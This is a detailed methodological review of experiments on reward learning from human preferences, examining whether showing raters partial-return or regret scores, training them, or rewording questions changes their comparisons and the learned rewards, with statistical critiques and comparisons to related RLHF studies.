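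The remaining mismatches could come from slips, from gaps too small for raters to care about, or from raters who relied on their own judgment. Suppose that each answer either copied the number or was the answer the rater would have given without it. Raters would then have had to copy the number 52% of the time to raise the accuracy for partial return from 48.6% to 75.3%, and 45% of the time to produce the gain for regret. This could mean that about half of the raters always copied and the rest never did, or that everyone copied about half of the time. The paper gives only group averages, and distinguishing these cases would require each rater's accuracy.

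### Whether the displays only taught the reward

Each group's answers fitted its own target model best, which is the researchers' main reply to the objection that the displays only taught raters the reward. This held at every positive reward scale they tried, so it doesn't depend on a favorable choice of scale.

They also replied that they had excluded people who did poorly on the comprehension survey. This reply is weaker because the survey didn't test whether raters remembered the size of the rewards and penalties. Its seven questions covered points such as the goal of the game, what happens when the van hits a sheep, and whether entering a brick area is ever a good choice. A rater could pass without remembering that each move on a brick road loses 2 or that the delivery earns 50, so the display could still have taught them these amounts.

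The main reply is also weaker for the regret group than for the other group. It assumes that a rater who understands the rewards better will match both models more often, which is impossible on pairs where the models disagree. A rater might already be trying to judge how well the van was driven, but often misjudge which route is best. If the screen shows the exact opportunity cost, this person will match the regret model more often and, on those pairs, the partial return model less often. The regret group's results could therefore come from people who judged in the same way as before, but with better information. Much of that information was about the best possible play rather than the rewards, and the best play is hard to work out even for someone who remembers every reward.

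The score group is harder to explain this way. Raters leaned toward regret when they saw no numbers, so a better grasp of the rewards should have moved them further toward regret on the pairs where the models disagree. Instead, the score group moved a long way toward partial return. Better knowledge might have raised their accuracy somewhat on the pairs where the models agree, but it wouldn't explain why they gave less weight to where the van ended up. The score group is therefore better evidence than the regret group that a display can change the basis on which people choose, because the regret display may only have helped people do what they were already trying to do.

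### Whether raters guessed what the researchers wanted

Even without instructions, a number next to each path is a strong hint. Raters had learned in the lessons that the aim of the game was to maximize profit, and this was the correct answer in the survey. When they then see two scores and the question "Which shows better behavior?", they may reasonably conclude that the path with the higher score is the right answer, even if they don't know the researchers' hypothesis. Workers with a 99% approval rating may also be keener to give the answer they think is expected, to protect that rating.

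The experiment gives little evidence about whether raters treated the displayed numbers as an answer key. None of the comprehension questions asked raters what they thought the numbers were for, and their payment didn't depend on their choices. The mismatched answers suggest that many raters didn't use the numbers this way, though some of those answers may be ties or mistakes.

Other research suggests that people consider what their answers are for. In work by Lauren Treiman and colleagues, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, people who believed their responses would train an AI system adjusted them, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm. This differs from trying to please a researcher, but it supports the view, also taken in Hatgis-Kessell's paper, that ratings are more like survey answers than direct readings of a stable preference.

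The wording of the question may also have affected the results. "Better behavior" sounds like it refers to how well the van was driven, which is closer to regret than to a sum of rewards. All three groups answered the same question, so the wording alone can't explain the differences between them. But it may have raised the control group's agreement with regret, leaving less room for the regret display to increase it. In later experiments, the researchers changed the standard question to "Which path do you prefer?"

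Whether raters found the number helpful or took it as a hint about the expected answer matters a great deal if someone wants to use the same display with a number that might be wrong, though not if the only goal is to make answers fit a preference model. A useful test would be to show one group both the score and the opportunity cost, on pairs where the two favor different segments. Raters would then have no single number to treat as the expected answer, and their choices would show which one they found more convincing.

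### Different pairs, repeated raters and lost records

No two raters judged the same pairs, so the researchers couldn't compare answers to the same pair with and without the numbers, or measure how often two people in the same group agreed. One group could also have received easier pairs by chance, but each group had well over a thousand pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 points or more. The unequal mix of pairs from the two rounds may have contributed to the difference. The researchers fixed the problem in their later experiments by giving every group the same pairs.

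A related weakness is that the statistical tests treat every answer as independent. Each rater gave dozens of answers, and a person who follows the score on one pair will probably follow it on the next. The p-values therefore understate the uncertainty.

In the worst case, all of a rater's answers together would carry no more information than a single answer, leaving 64, 65 and 50 independent observations in the three groups instead of thousands. By a rough calculation, the difference for partial return would still be about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and the difference for regret would be about 2.3 times. The partial return result would remain convincing, and the regret result would be weaker but still hard to attribute to chance. Real raters' answers are less uniform than this, so the true strength of the evidence lies between the worst case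 and the published tests.

The origin of the control group is less clear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that assignment in their experiments was random, which should make the groups alike except for the display. But the control group's 50 raters gave 1,793 answers, close to the 1,812 that Knox and colleagues collected from 50 raters for their 2022 dataset. Neither paper says that these are the same people. The 2022 answers covered only 1,245 different pairs, so some pairs must have appeared more than once, while the later paper says that no two raters shared a pair. This suggests that the raters were different people. If the control group did come from an earlier study, the groups might also differ in when the researchers recruited them.

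The most serious gap in the records is that the researchers lost the data they excluded, through a data management error, and don't know how many people it came from. They had applied the two rules from the 2022 study, removing anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep or who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on the comprehension survey. They chose the 4.5 threshold by looking at a histogram of the scores. In 2022, these rules removed 93 of 143 participants. If the rate was similar here, the results describe only about a third of the people who took part.

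The exclusions could also have made the groups less alike, because the researchers applied both rules after raters had seen the displays. The score screen shows hitting a sheep as a loss of at least 50, next to a score that is usually only slightly below zero. A careless rater who copies the higher score will never choose the sheep, while an equally careless rater in the control group might choose it and be removed. The score group would then keep more careless raters, whose copying would raise its accuracy.

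Exclusion rates differed widely in a later experiment, in which the researchers trained people to follow a preference model. They removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the group trained on partial return, and 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. Without the lost records, nobody can check whether exclusion rates also varied this much here, or whether a different threshold would have changed the results.

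## Whether the displays improved the learned reward

Getting raters to follow a number is useful only if the agent then behaves better, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave each group's answers to a learning algorithm, found the best way to drive under the learned reward function, and measured how good that driving was under the true reward. They predicted that an algorithm that assumes a particular preference model would work better with answers from raters who had seen that model's number.

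### From answers to driving

The researchers first fitted a linear reward function to the raters' answers. This function is a weighted sum of features of each move, such as whether the van enters a brick road or a cell with a coin. The true reward has the same form, so the algorithm only had to find the weights. A neural network learning from camera images would also have to discover which aspects of the game matter.

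The researchers entered each answer twice, the second time with the two segments swapped, so that the algorithm couldn't learn to favor whichever segment came first.

Finding the weights is simple for partial return, because the software only counts the features in each segment and multiplies them by the weights. Regret also depends on V*, which changes whenever the weights do. Solving the game again after every adjustment would be slow, so the researchers used a shortcut from Knox and colleagues. It starts with a fixed set of policies, each the best way to drive under some randomly generated reward function. For every policy and starting cell, the software calculates in advance the expected number of times the van will encounter each feature. These expected counts are called successor features.

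Suppose one policy drives straight to a destination five moves away, and another hits a sheep in the next cell. The counts are four plain moves and one delivery for the first policy, and one sheep for the second. Under the true weights, the first is worth 4 × (−1) + 50 = 46 and the second −50. If the weights change, the software can multiply the same counts by the new weights. It estimates V* as roughly the highest of these totals. The estimate is too low if no policy in the collection suits the new weights, so the algorithm only approximates regret.

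The second step used value iteration, a standard method, to find the best driving under the learned reward. The software starts with a guess for the value of every cell. It repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of one move's reward and the next cell's value, until the values barely change. In each cell, the van takes the move with the highest sum, with ties broken at random.

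A badly learned reward function can make the van avoid the destination forever, and its true losses would then grow without limit. To keep them finite, the researchers gave each move 0.999 times the weight of the move before it. A delivery from five moves away is then worth about 45.8 instead of 46, and driving on plain roads forever is worth −1,000.

The third step was to score the driving with the true reward. The researchers averaged the van's total over all possible starting cells and converted it to a standard scale:

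normalized return = (van's average − random driving's average) / (best possible average − random driving's average)

Random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. The researchers called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. If random driving averaged −60 and the best policy averaged 40, for example, the van would need to average more than 30 to be near-optimal.

The formula in the January 2025 version of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' paper divides by the best possible average alone. Under that formula, the van in this example would pass with an average of just −24. The formula is probably a misprint, because the same version gives perfect driving a score of 1, which fits only the later formula.

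### Training sets of different sizes

The researchers also tested how the results depended on the number of answers. They randomly cut every group's data to 1,793 answers, the size of the control group's dataset. They shuffled each dataset, divided it into equal parts, and learned a separate reward function from each part. They repeated this with ten random seeds and plotted the percentage of reward functions that led to near-optimal driving. For example, dividing a dataset into ten parts gives about 179 answers per part, and ten seeds would produce 100 reward functions from training sets of that size.

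Shuffling shows how much the result depends on which answers end up in the same training set. Every shuffle uses the same raters, so shuffling can't show how much the result depends on which people the researchers recruited. If one group happened to contain unusually careful people, its results would be better in all ten shuffles.

The repetitions also become less informative as the training sets grow, because they have more answers in common. Two random halves of a dataset share about half their answers. In the 2022 study, the largest training set was the whole dataset. If that was also true here, all ten shuffles of the control group's data contained the same answers at the largest size, so the percentage there reflects little more than a single result.

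### What the curves show

When the algorithm assumed partial return, answers from raters who had seen the score led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers at every size except the largest, where the two groups were equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a comparable pattern for raters who had seen the regret when the algorithm assumed regret. They also measured how often the van did better than random driving, a much easier standard, and the groups generally ranked in the same order.

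Displaying partial return may have reduced the number of answers needed for good driving, but it didn't make near-optimal driving more common when answers were plentiful, perhaps because the control group had little room for improvement. In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that both preference models always led to near-optimal driving with training sets of about 180 answers or more, although their raters saw no numbers during the comparisons. Average returns still differed slightly between the models at these sizes, so a pass mark of 0.9 can miss small differences between good policies.

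Good driving in this game doesn't require exact weights. A van that learns −2 for a plain move and 80 for the delivery will usually take the same route as one that learns −1 and 50. This would explain how the control group caught up even though fewer than half of its answers matched the partial return model. The answers evidently didn't have to match the model closely to produce a good reward function, at least when there were this many of them and so few weights to learn.

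The size of the gain is hard to state because the researchers plotted the percentages without listing them. They also judged the comparison by eye. The caption points to the gap between the curves, and the summary table labels these verdicts qualitative. For the 2022 study, the researchers ran significance tests on learned rewards, but they were comparing two algorithms on the same training sets. In the display experiment, the training sets came from different people who judged different pairs. A suitable test would redraw whole raters at random, with all of their answers, and count how often the control group came out ahead.

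A later experiment gives some reason to be cautious about curves like these. The researchers trained people to follow regret in the delivery game and then asked them to judge segments from a different game. The training had no measurable effect on conformity, with 72.6% of the trained group's answers matching the regret model, compared with 72.9% of the control group's. Yet the trained group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often. Perhaps the training improved the answers in ways the conformity measures did not capture, or gaps of this kind can arise by chance when each group has only ten raters.

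### Fewer early endings in the control group

The display experiment's groups also differed in the pairs they judged. Just 8 raters in the control group took part in the second round, which added the pairs with an early ending, compared with 25 who saw the score and 22 who saw the regret. The resulting mixes were very different:

| Group | First-round pairs | Pairs with an early ending | Share with an early ending | Expected number after the cut to 1,793 |
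|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,418 | 375 | 21% | 375 |
| Score | 1,359 | 1,173 | 46% | about 831 |
| Regret | 1,501 | 1,030 | 41% | about 730 |

Cutting the datasets at random made them equal in size but left the shares roughly unchanged. This matters for partial return, because pairs of equal length can't reveal an error that is the same at every step. Knox and colleagues had collected early-ending pairs in 2022 solely to help the algorithm that assumes partial return, which drove worse than random without them.

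In the display experiment, a training set of 20 answers from the score group would contain about nine early endings, compared with about four in a set from the control group. The algorithm might therefore have done better with the score group's data even if the display had changed nobody's mind. This advantage should shrink as the training sets grow, because the control group's sets would eventually contain enough early endings too. The published curves match this pattern, with a gap at smaller sizes and a tie at the largest.

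Some of the gain for partial return may come from the mix of pairs. This is an inference from the published counts, not a finding of the study, and it doesn't rule out an effect of the display on the learned reward. The data and code are public, so others could check by repeating the analysis with 375 early-ending pairs and 1,359 first-round pairs from every group.

The result for regret is less vulnerable to this problem because an algorithm that assumes regret can detect a constant error without pairs that include early endings. When the researchers later added such pairs to another dataset, the algorithm's results hardly changed.

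The mix may also have affected the conformity figures, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't make clear whether these figures include both rounds. The main text of the April 2026 version counts only the first-round raters. The January 2025 version gives the same accuracies but counts the raters from both rounds, which suggests that the figures include all the data.

If they do, the mix could have made the displays look more effective than they were. Many early endings are easy cases for partial return, because people will usually choose a delivery over three plain moves whether or not they see the score.

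A rough calculation puts a limit on this effect. Suppose the control group's answers matched the partial return model on every early-ending pair. To reach 48.6% overall, they must have matched it on 35% of the other pairs. With the score group's mix of pairs, the same raters would have reached 65.1% without any display. Raters who saw the score reached 75.3%, so even in this extreme case about 10 of the 27 points of difference remain. The same calculation for regret leaves about 9 of 20 points. The displays therefore still had an effect, but it could be less than half the reported differences. This problem disappears if the figures include only the first round.

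### Faithful answers that led to poor rewards

In the experiment that trained raters to follow a preference model, every group judged the same 500 pairs, which avoided the unequal mix. Raters trained on partial return matched that model in 75.5% of their answers, almost the same share as raters who saw the score on the screen. Yet the algorithm that assumes partial return often did poorly with the trained raters' answers, and the researchers mark this result in their summary table as the opposite of what they predicted. The algorithm often failed with the control group's answers too.

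Only 72 of the 500 pairs (14%) had a segment that ended early, so most answers couldn't reveal a constant error, no matter how closely raters followed the score.

In the January 2025 version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noted that the same algorithm did better with answers from raters trained on the other model, regret, at least with larger training sets. They suggest that the algorithm may have wrongly treated these raters' judgments of each move as rewards, which can still produce good driving, but they leave this for future work.

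If the features describe only road surfaces and objects, three plain moves toward the destination would have the same features as three plain moves away from it. The algorithm would then have to give both the same total, so it couldn't represent the judgment that one is better, and the good driving would need another explanation.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added 50 artificial answers about early endings to each dataset. These made up only about a tenth of each enlarged dataset, but they improved the partial return algorithm's results for every group.

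The artificial answers also added information computed from the true reward, so the improvement might not come entirely from the early endings. Adding 50 artificial answers about ordinary pairs instead would have helped test this. Still, the additions hardly changed the results of the algorithm that assumes regret, which suggests that they fixed a specific weakness of partial return and didn't just provide more or cleaner data.

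Outside an experiment, the true reward is unknown, so nobody could generate these answers. But a designer could make sure raters see enough pairs with early endings, since selecting those pairs requires only a record of when each episode ended.

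## Displays compared with training raters and rewording the question

The display in the main experiment required the true reward, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two methods that showed no numbers next to the paths. In one experiment, they trained raters to work out partial return or regret themselves, and in another, they changed only the question raters answered. If training or rewording could change answers as much as showing exact numbers, the display would add little.

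### Teaching raters to work out the number

For the training experiment, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, another online marketplace for paid studies, and kept ten in each group. The partial return group drove the van around practice maps while the screen showed a running total, the "score so far". They then calculated this score for three segments and got feedback on their answers.

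Three rounds of six practice pairs followed. In the first round, raters used their own judgment. Before the second, the researchers told them to choose the path with the higher score so far and went through an example. Before the third, they told raters what to ignore, such as whether the van looked likely to score more later. In the last two rounds, the software showed raters after each answer whether it was correct and why.

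The regret group judged the same practice pairs but had more to learn. They first learned the score so far, then the "biggest possible score increase", which is the optimal value of the end state. Adding the two gives the "biggest possible final score". In this experiment, both segments in a pair started in the same cell, so the path with the higher total always had the lower regret, and raters didn't need to consider the starting value.

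Regret takes much more work to calculate than partial return. A rater in the partial return group only adds up the rewards from three steps for each path. A rater in the regret group also has to find the best route from the end of each path, work out what it would earn, and add that to the score. Because the map has brick roads and roadblocks, the best route may not be the shortest.

Raters then judged 50 pairs each on the main map, without numbers or feedback. The partial return group's answers matched the partial return model 75.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% for an untrained control group. The regret group's answers matched the regret model 75.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the control group. Out of 500 answers per group, the control group chose "can't tell" 27 times, the regret group 9 times and the partial return group 3 times.

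The groups differed in the questions they answered as well as in their training. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group answered a similar question about the final score. The last two questions require raters to make a calculation instead of stating a preference. The control group had also learned what "score so far" meant, so changing the question alone might have produced part of the 22-point gain. Testing this would have required a group with the control group's lessons and the partial return group's question.

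### Judging a different game

Training people and collecting their answers in the same game isn't realistic, because the researchers knew that game's reward function. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues said an important next step would be teaching the rule in one setting and collecting answers in another with a different reward function. The April 2026 version includes this experiment, again with ten raters per group.

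Raters learned the rule in the delivery game, then learned a new game in which a spaceship travels to Earth. A plain move earns −5 and a move through an asteroid field −15. A gold nugget adds 3 and space junk subtracts 1. Reaching Earth earns 50, and the worst ending earns −100. A move onto a nugget earns −2, whereas a move onto a coin in the delivery game earns 0, so raters couldn't reuse their old sums. The control group learned both games but was not taught a rule for choosing.

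The partial return training carried over well, with 86.3% of answers matching the model, compared with 60.0% in the control group. The regret training had no measurable effect, with 72.6% of answers matching, compared with 72.9% in the control group.

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired raters out. Raters scored how hard it was to focus from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), and the average was 2.4 in the regret group and 1.2 in the partial return group. They also rated how good they were at working out the number they had learned about, with 7 meaning very good. The regret group averaged 4.6 and the partial return group 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither was when raters trained and judged in the same game.

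These ratings support the claim that regret is hard to calculate more than the claim that raters were exhausted, since the average of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale.

The result also has a simpler explanation. The control group matched regret in 72.9% of answers, and the trained raters in the delivery game had reached only 75.4%. If trained raters had done equally well in the space game, they would have beaten the control group by 2.5 points, far too small a difference to detect with ten raters per group. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether regret training carries over to a new game.

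### Changing only the question

In the wording experiment, all raters had the same lessons as the training experiment's control group and judged pairs from the same set of 500. One group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", a wording meant to favor partial return. Another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to favor regret. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?"

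The question about outcomes raised agreement with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%. The question about decision-making had no clear effect on agreement with regret, which went from 69.9% to 68.7%. The loss for regret improved slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.685).

The researchers picked these questions from their own suggestions by ranked-choice voting, so other wordings might work better. One question they rejected, "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", expresses the assumption behind partial return more exactly, because it makes clear that nothing after the clip counts. "Immediate outcomes" is vaguer, since a rater could reasonably think that ending up close to the destination is one.

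This experiment had only nine raters per group. The researchers couldn't find a tenth person for the decision-making group who passed the comprehension checks before the participant pool might have changed. By then they had excluded 33 of 60 participants, so the results describe fewer than half of those who took part.

### The accuracies side by side

The table gives the noiseless accuracy for each method. Each row compares a group with the control group from the same experiment.

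| Method | Target model | Control | After the intervention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | +26.7 points |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | +19.9 points |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | +21.8 points |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | +6.6 points |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | +26.3 points |
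| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | −0.3 points |
| Wording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | +10.4 points |
| Wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | −1.2 points |

People who saw the display and people who were trained matched regret at nearly the same rate, within half a point of each other. The display's gain over its control group was larger, at 19.9 points compared with 6.6 for training, mostly because the control groups differed. They matched regret in 55.9% of answers in the display experiment and 68.8% in the training experiment.

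Those control groups had different tasks. The display experiment had many pairs where partial return and regret rank the segments differently, and paired segments in its first round started in different places. The later experiments mostly used random moves and gave both segments in a pair the same start. A shared start makes regret easier to follow without help, because raters who ignore the starting value can still choose correctly.

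The experiments also recruited people from different websites, and their control groups answered different questions, so we can't rank the methods by comparing their gains. Equal final accuracies don't prove that the display and the training were equally effective either, because the same accuracy may be harder to reach on one set of pairs than on another.

The small groups add more uncertainty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the number of pairs by checking how many answers from the display experiment they needed to detect its effect reliably. A sample large enough to detect a 20-point effect may be too small to detect a 6-point one. The check also counted answers rather than people.

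The paper doesn't report how much accuracy varied between raters. If the standard deviation was 10 points, a difference between two groups of ten would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The two gains from partial return training would then be about five and six times their standard errors, which is convincing. The wording gain for partial return would be a little over twice its standard error, and the 6.6-point gain from regret training only about one and a half times.

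The published p-values for these accuracies are inconclusive because they treat each answer as independent, and at least one doesn't fit the percentages. The paper gives p = 0.049 for the 26-point gain in the space game, but a gain that large across several hundred answers per group should produce a far smaller value. The separate test on the losses gave p < 0.01.

### Why partial return is easier to teach than regret

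Despite these problems, every method in the table moved people further toward partial return than toward regret, and every control group was closer to regret to begin with. Raters seem to judge partly by regret already, which leaves less room to move them in that direction.

Raters' opinions of the rules fit this explanation. After the training experiment in the delivery game, the researchers reminded raters which path the training had called better and asked how often they had agreed, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Agreement averaged 4.2 in the partial return group and 6.3 in the regret group, a difference nearly four times its standard error even when each rater counts only once. After the space game, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. Raters may have wanted to please the researchers, but that pressure applied to both groups.

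Raters followed partial return although they often disagreed with it. This isn't necessarily a problem for the algorithm, which only needs raters' answers to reflect the sums of rewards, even if they think those sums are a poor way to judge driving. But people who doubt a rule may drift away from it over a long session without feedback. The partial return group's answers also often led to poor reward functions, so following the rule wasn't enough to produce good driving.

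People already accept the rule of comparing trajectories by regret, but they have trouble calculating it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching raters to estimate regret by quick intuition instead, as untrained raters already seem to do.

Research on teaching people to plan offers some support for this idea. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) argue that calculating the expected value of every option is often too slow to be a good strategy. They had people guide a spider through a web. The largest rewards and losses were at the end of each path, and people had to pay to reveal them, so the best strategy was to check the possible end points first.

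Some participants got feedback on which rewards they chose to reveal, and others only on which way they moved. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is optimal, the first group scored 94 in later tests, compared with 74 for the second group and 77 for people who got no feedback. The first group also did better on a harder flight-planning task, scoring 75 points compared with about 57 for each of the other groups.

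A similar lesson might teach raters to look first at where each path ends, and to check the rewards along the way only if the end points are about equally good. This would be much less work than finding two optimal values and adding them to two scores. But Callaway and colleagues studied people choosing their own moves, and nobody has tested whether such a lesson improves judgments of an agent's behavior.

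### When to use a display and when to train

A display does the calculation for raters. If they see an opportunity cost of 2 next to one of 0, they don't need to find the best route, remember the penalty for a brick road or stay alert through dozens of sums. This helps most with regret, because raters can work out a partial return themselves by adding a few numbers.

Similar help has also been tested on people making their own decisions. In *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested a method that aligns the immediate reward for an action with its long-term value, so that people have less need to plan ahead. Their four experiments suggest that it can help people make better decisions faster. Like a regret display, this method requires a source of long-term values.

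Training raters doesn't require those values for the task they will judge. The designer can teach them the rule in a practice game with a known reward function, then ask them about a task where the reward is unknown. Raters never see a number computed from the designer's guess, so they can't copy its errors. If the designer forgets about flooded streets, a rater who has learned to add up good and bad events can still give the flood the weight they think it deserves. Rewording the question has the same advantage and takes no extra time, but its effect was smaller.

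The space game tested only part of this. The researchers told raters that an asteroid field was worth −15, so they didn't have to decide how bad one was. In a real task, raters would have to weight events themselves before adding them up, and these experiments don't show how consistently people can do that.

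## Showing returns when the true reward is not available

Designers can train raters or reword the question without showing them any numbers. A designer who still wants to show returns has to compute them from a reward function other than the true one. This could be a simulator's built-in reward, a rough guess, or the reward model's latest estimate. Researchers can also assign raters a reward function, which helps measure how reliable the raters are.

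### The reward that comes with a simulator

Many robot simulators include a reward function for testing algorithms. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues appear to have shown raters returns from such a function. Their method starts with a rough reward function and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it. In most of their experiments, a program made the comparisons using the simulator's reward. To test the method with people, they collected 400 answers from five volunteers about a simulated robot arm opening a window.

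The volunteers read a description of the task and did a short practice round. They then watched pairs of animations, with each segment's return shown above it, and pressed an arrow key to choose one. They could also record a tie, but the researchers wanted them to avoid this. The return was offered as a tiebreaker for pairs they couldn't decide on.

Cao and colleagues don't explicitly say which reward function produced the returns. They report that in comparisons like one they illustrate, most raters preferred the segment with the lower return. They explain that a segment can score well "under the true reward" and still look clumsy or indirect. Elsewhere in the paper, the true reward is the simulator's own, so the volunteers probably saw returns calculated with that reward.

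Such disagreements are unsurprising given the simulator's formula. The reward for each step depends on how close the gripper is to the handle and how close the window is to being open, with a maximum of 10. It doesn't measure how smoothly the arm moves. An arm that holds the handle of an open window earns 10 at every step, or 500 over a 50-step segment. It would earn less if it spent the segment reaching for the handle and opening the window, even though it would make more progress. A rater who cares about progress, as many did in the delivery game, could easily prefer the segment with the lower return.

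These raters evidently didn't always follow the displayed number. But the study had no group without the display, so it can't show how much the display changed their answers. The remark about lower returns also applies to only one kind of comparison, not to all 400 answers.

A tiebreaker has the most influence when a rater has no preference. Suppose the volunteers couldn't decide on 80 of the 400 pairs and followed the return each time. A fifth of the answers would then reflect the simulator's reward instead of the volunteers' own judgment. Marking those pairs as ties would be more informative, because a tie indicates that two segments are about equally good. Following the return would also make the study a weaker test of learning from people, since the program in the other experiments used the same reward.

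Christiano and colleagues explained in words how their contractors should compare clips and break ties. For the hopping robot, the contractors first judged how far its center moved to the right and, if the two clips were roughly equal, how high the center was. Under such a rule, the designer still chooses what matters, but raters have to look at the clips to apply it. The researchers also removed a penalty for large twisting forces from the simulator's reward, because raters couldn't see these forces. A display of the forces would have given raters the missing information without changing the reward.

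### Hidden scores in Atari games

Atari games show the player's score, a kind of return, on the screen. Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black area in all seven games they used. They also hid the number of enemy ships in *BeamRider* and the speedometer in *Enduro*. They wanted the algorithm to infer the reward from the events of the game, and inferring it from a visible score would be trivial. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also hid the score for this reason in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

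Both papers describe this as a change to the agent's training environment. Neither specifies whether the raters' clips also had the black area, so these studies aren't evidence about what happens when raters can't see a score. The contractors had instructions to judge only what happened in the clip, and those in the 2017 study first played the game for five minutes.

In a final evaluation in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, three people compared trajectories labeled A and B without knowing which agent had produced them or what rewards they had earned. Hiding the rewards kept them from influencing the judgments that the researchers used to check their results.

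The game score also may not reflect what raters want. Ibarz and colleagues compared human answers with those of a program that followed the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the human rater penalized deaths, which don't affect the score, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Agents trained on human answers earned clearly lower scores in all three games. Rater mistakes also contributed to the lower score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which was especially sensitive to errors. Across the experiments, 5% to 10% of human answers were wrong.

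Showing raters the score might have improved these results, because the researchers also used the score to evaluate the agents. But if the results improved because raters copied the score, their comparisons would have added no information to what the game already provided.

### A rough guess at the reward

Cao and colleagues also used several rough guesses at reward functions inside the algorithm. One came from the language model GPT-5, for a simulated two-legged robot that is supposed to walk at 1 meter per second or faster. At each step, the robot can earn up to 1 point for its speed, 0.5 for keeping its torso upright and 0.5 for keeping it at the right height. The speed points peak at exactly 1 meter per second and fall almost to zero for a robot that stands still or walks at 2 meters per second.

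Under GPT-5's formula, a robot with perfect posture therefore earns about 1 point per step whether it stands still or walks at 2 meters per second. The simulator's reward gives 0.17 for standing still and 1 for walking at that speed. A display based on GPT-5's formula would suggest to raters that standing still is as good as walking.

A bad guess does less harm if only the algorithm uses it. Cao and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of a sensible guess, so that the robot lost points for getting closer to its goal. Their method still learned to complete the task, but more slowly than a method that started without one. It could recover because the answers came from a program that used the simulator's reward and ignored the guess. If raters had seen the reversed returns and followed them, their answers would have reinforced the error.

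### The reward model's own estimate

A designer could instead show returns under the reward function learned so far, and update them after each round of answers. This seems better than a fixed guess, because the estimate should improve with each round. But if raters just choose the trajectory with the higher displayed return, their answers may appear to confirm a mistaken estimate.

In an invented example, the delivery van's first clips contain no flooded streets, so the estimated reward includes no penalty for them. Raters then compare a shortcut through a flood with a detour that takes two more moves, and the display puts the shortcut ahead by 2 points. Without the display, they would choose the detour 80% of the time. Suppose they copy the display in half of their answers and use their own judgment in the rest. They then choose the shortcut 60% of the time (50% from copying and 10% from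 their own judgment).

After this first round, the algorithm fits the new answers. In the logistic formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.4 points. The shortcut saves 2 points in moves, so the estimated penalty for the flood is 1.6. Without the display, the estimated penalty would have been about 3.4, and the van would have taken the detour.

In the second round, the display still shows the shortcut ahead, now by 0.4 points. If raters copy the display as often as before, they again choose the shortcut 60% of the time, so the estimate stays the same and more rounds won't correct it. The designer may even be reassured, because the estimate matches most of the answers in both rounds. Without the display, raters' answers would have matched the estimate only 20% of the time.

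In this example, the van keeps driving through the flood if raters copy more than 37.5% of the time. The accuracies in the display experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues would fit copying rates of 45% to 52%, but those raters saw correct numbers. People may copy less when a number looks wrong or when the displayed gap is small.

The error would shrink if raters averaged the display with their own values. Suppose the earlier rater, who scores the flood at −4, gives the display three quarters of the weight. If the algorithm used only the latest answers, the estimate would go from 0 to −1 after one round and −1.75 after two. Updating the display therefore helps when raters give some weight to their own values on every pair, but it may not help when they often simply copy the display.

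One safeguard would be to hide the returns for a random selection of pairs. In the example, raters would choose the shortcut 60% of the time with the display and 20% without it. This difference would reveal the error and show that raters copied the display about half of the time. The algorithm could then learn only from the answers that raters gave without the display.

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes software for collecting human feedback that includes a related display. An optional panel shows raters an estimate of how good their feedback is, for example by comparing a model trained on it with one based on a known reward. The panel is meant to reduce the frustration of getting no response. Raters can't copy their answer to each pair from this estimate, but they might adjust their answers to raise it, which would move them toward whatever reward the panel uses.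 The software was still in development, and the paper doesn't test how the panel affects answers.

### Calibrating raters with an assigned reward

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses a known reward function to measure how reliable people are. The researchers tell people how many points different events are worth and ask them to judge trajectories by those points. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can estimate how consistently each person chooses the better trajectory. The algorithm then uses this estimate when it learns an unknown reward function.

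The estimate, β, multiplies the difference between the two returns in the logistic formula, as the reward scale does in the display experiment. With a β of 0, the rater chooses at random, and a higher β means more consistent choices. A rater who picks the trajectory with the higher return 75% of the time when the returns differ by 2 has a β of 0.55. Many algorithms set β to 1 for every rater.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater mistakenly picks the trajectory whose return is 2 lower. Under the true reward function, this answer has a probability of 25% if the algorithm assumes a β of 0.55, but only about 0.25% if it assumes a β of 3. With the higher β, the algorithm will therefore strongly favor some other reward function that makes the mistake look correct. If a rater never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains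 one of the best explanations of their answers at any β.

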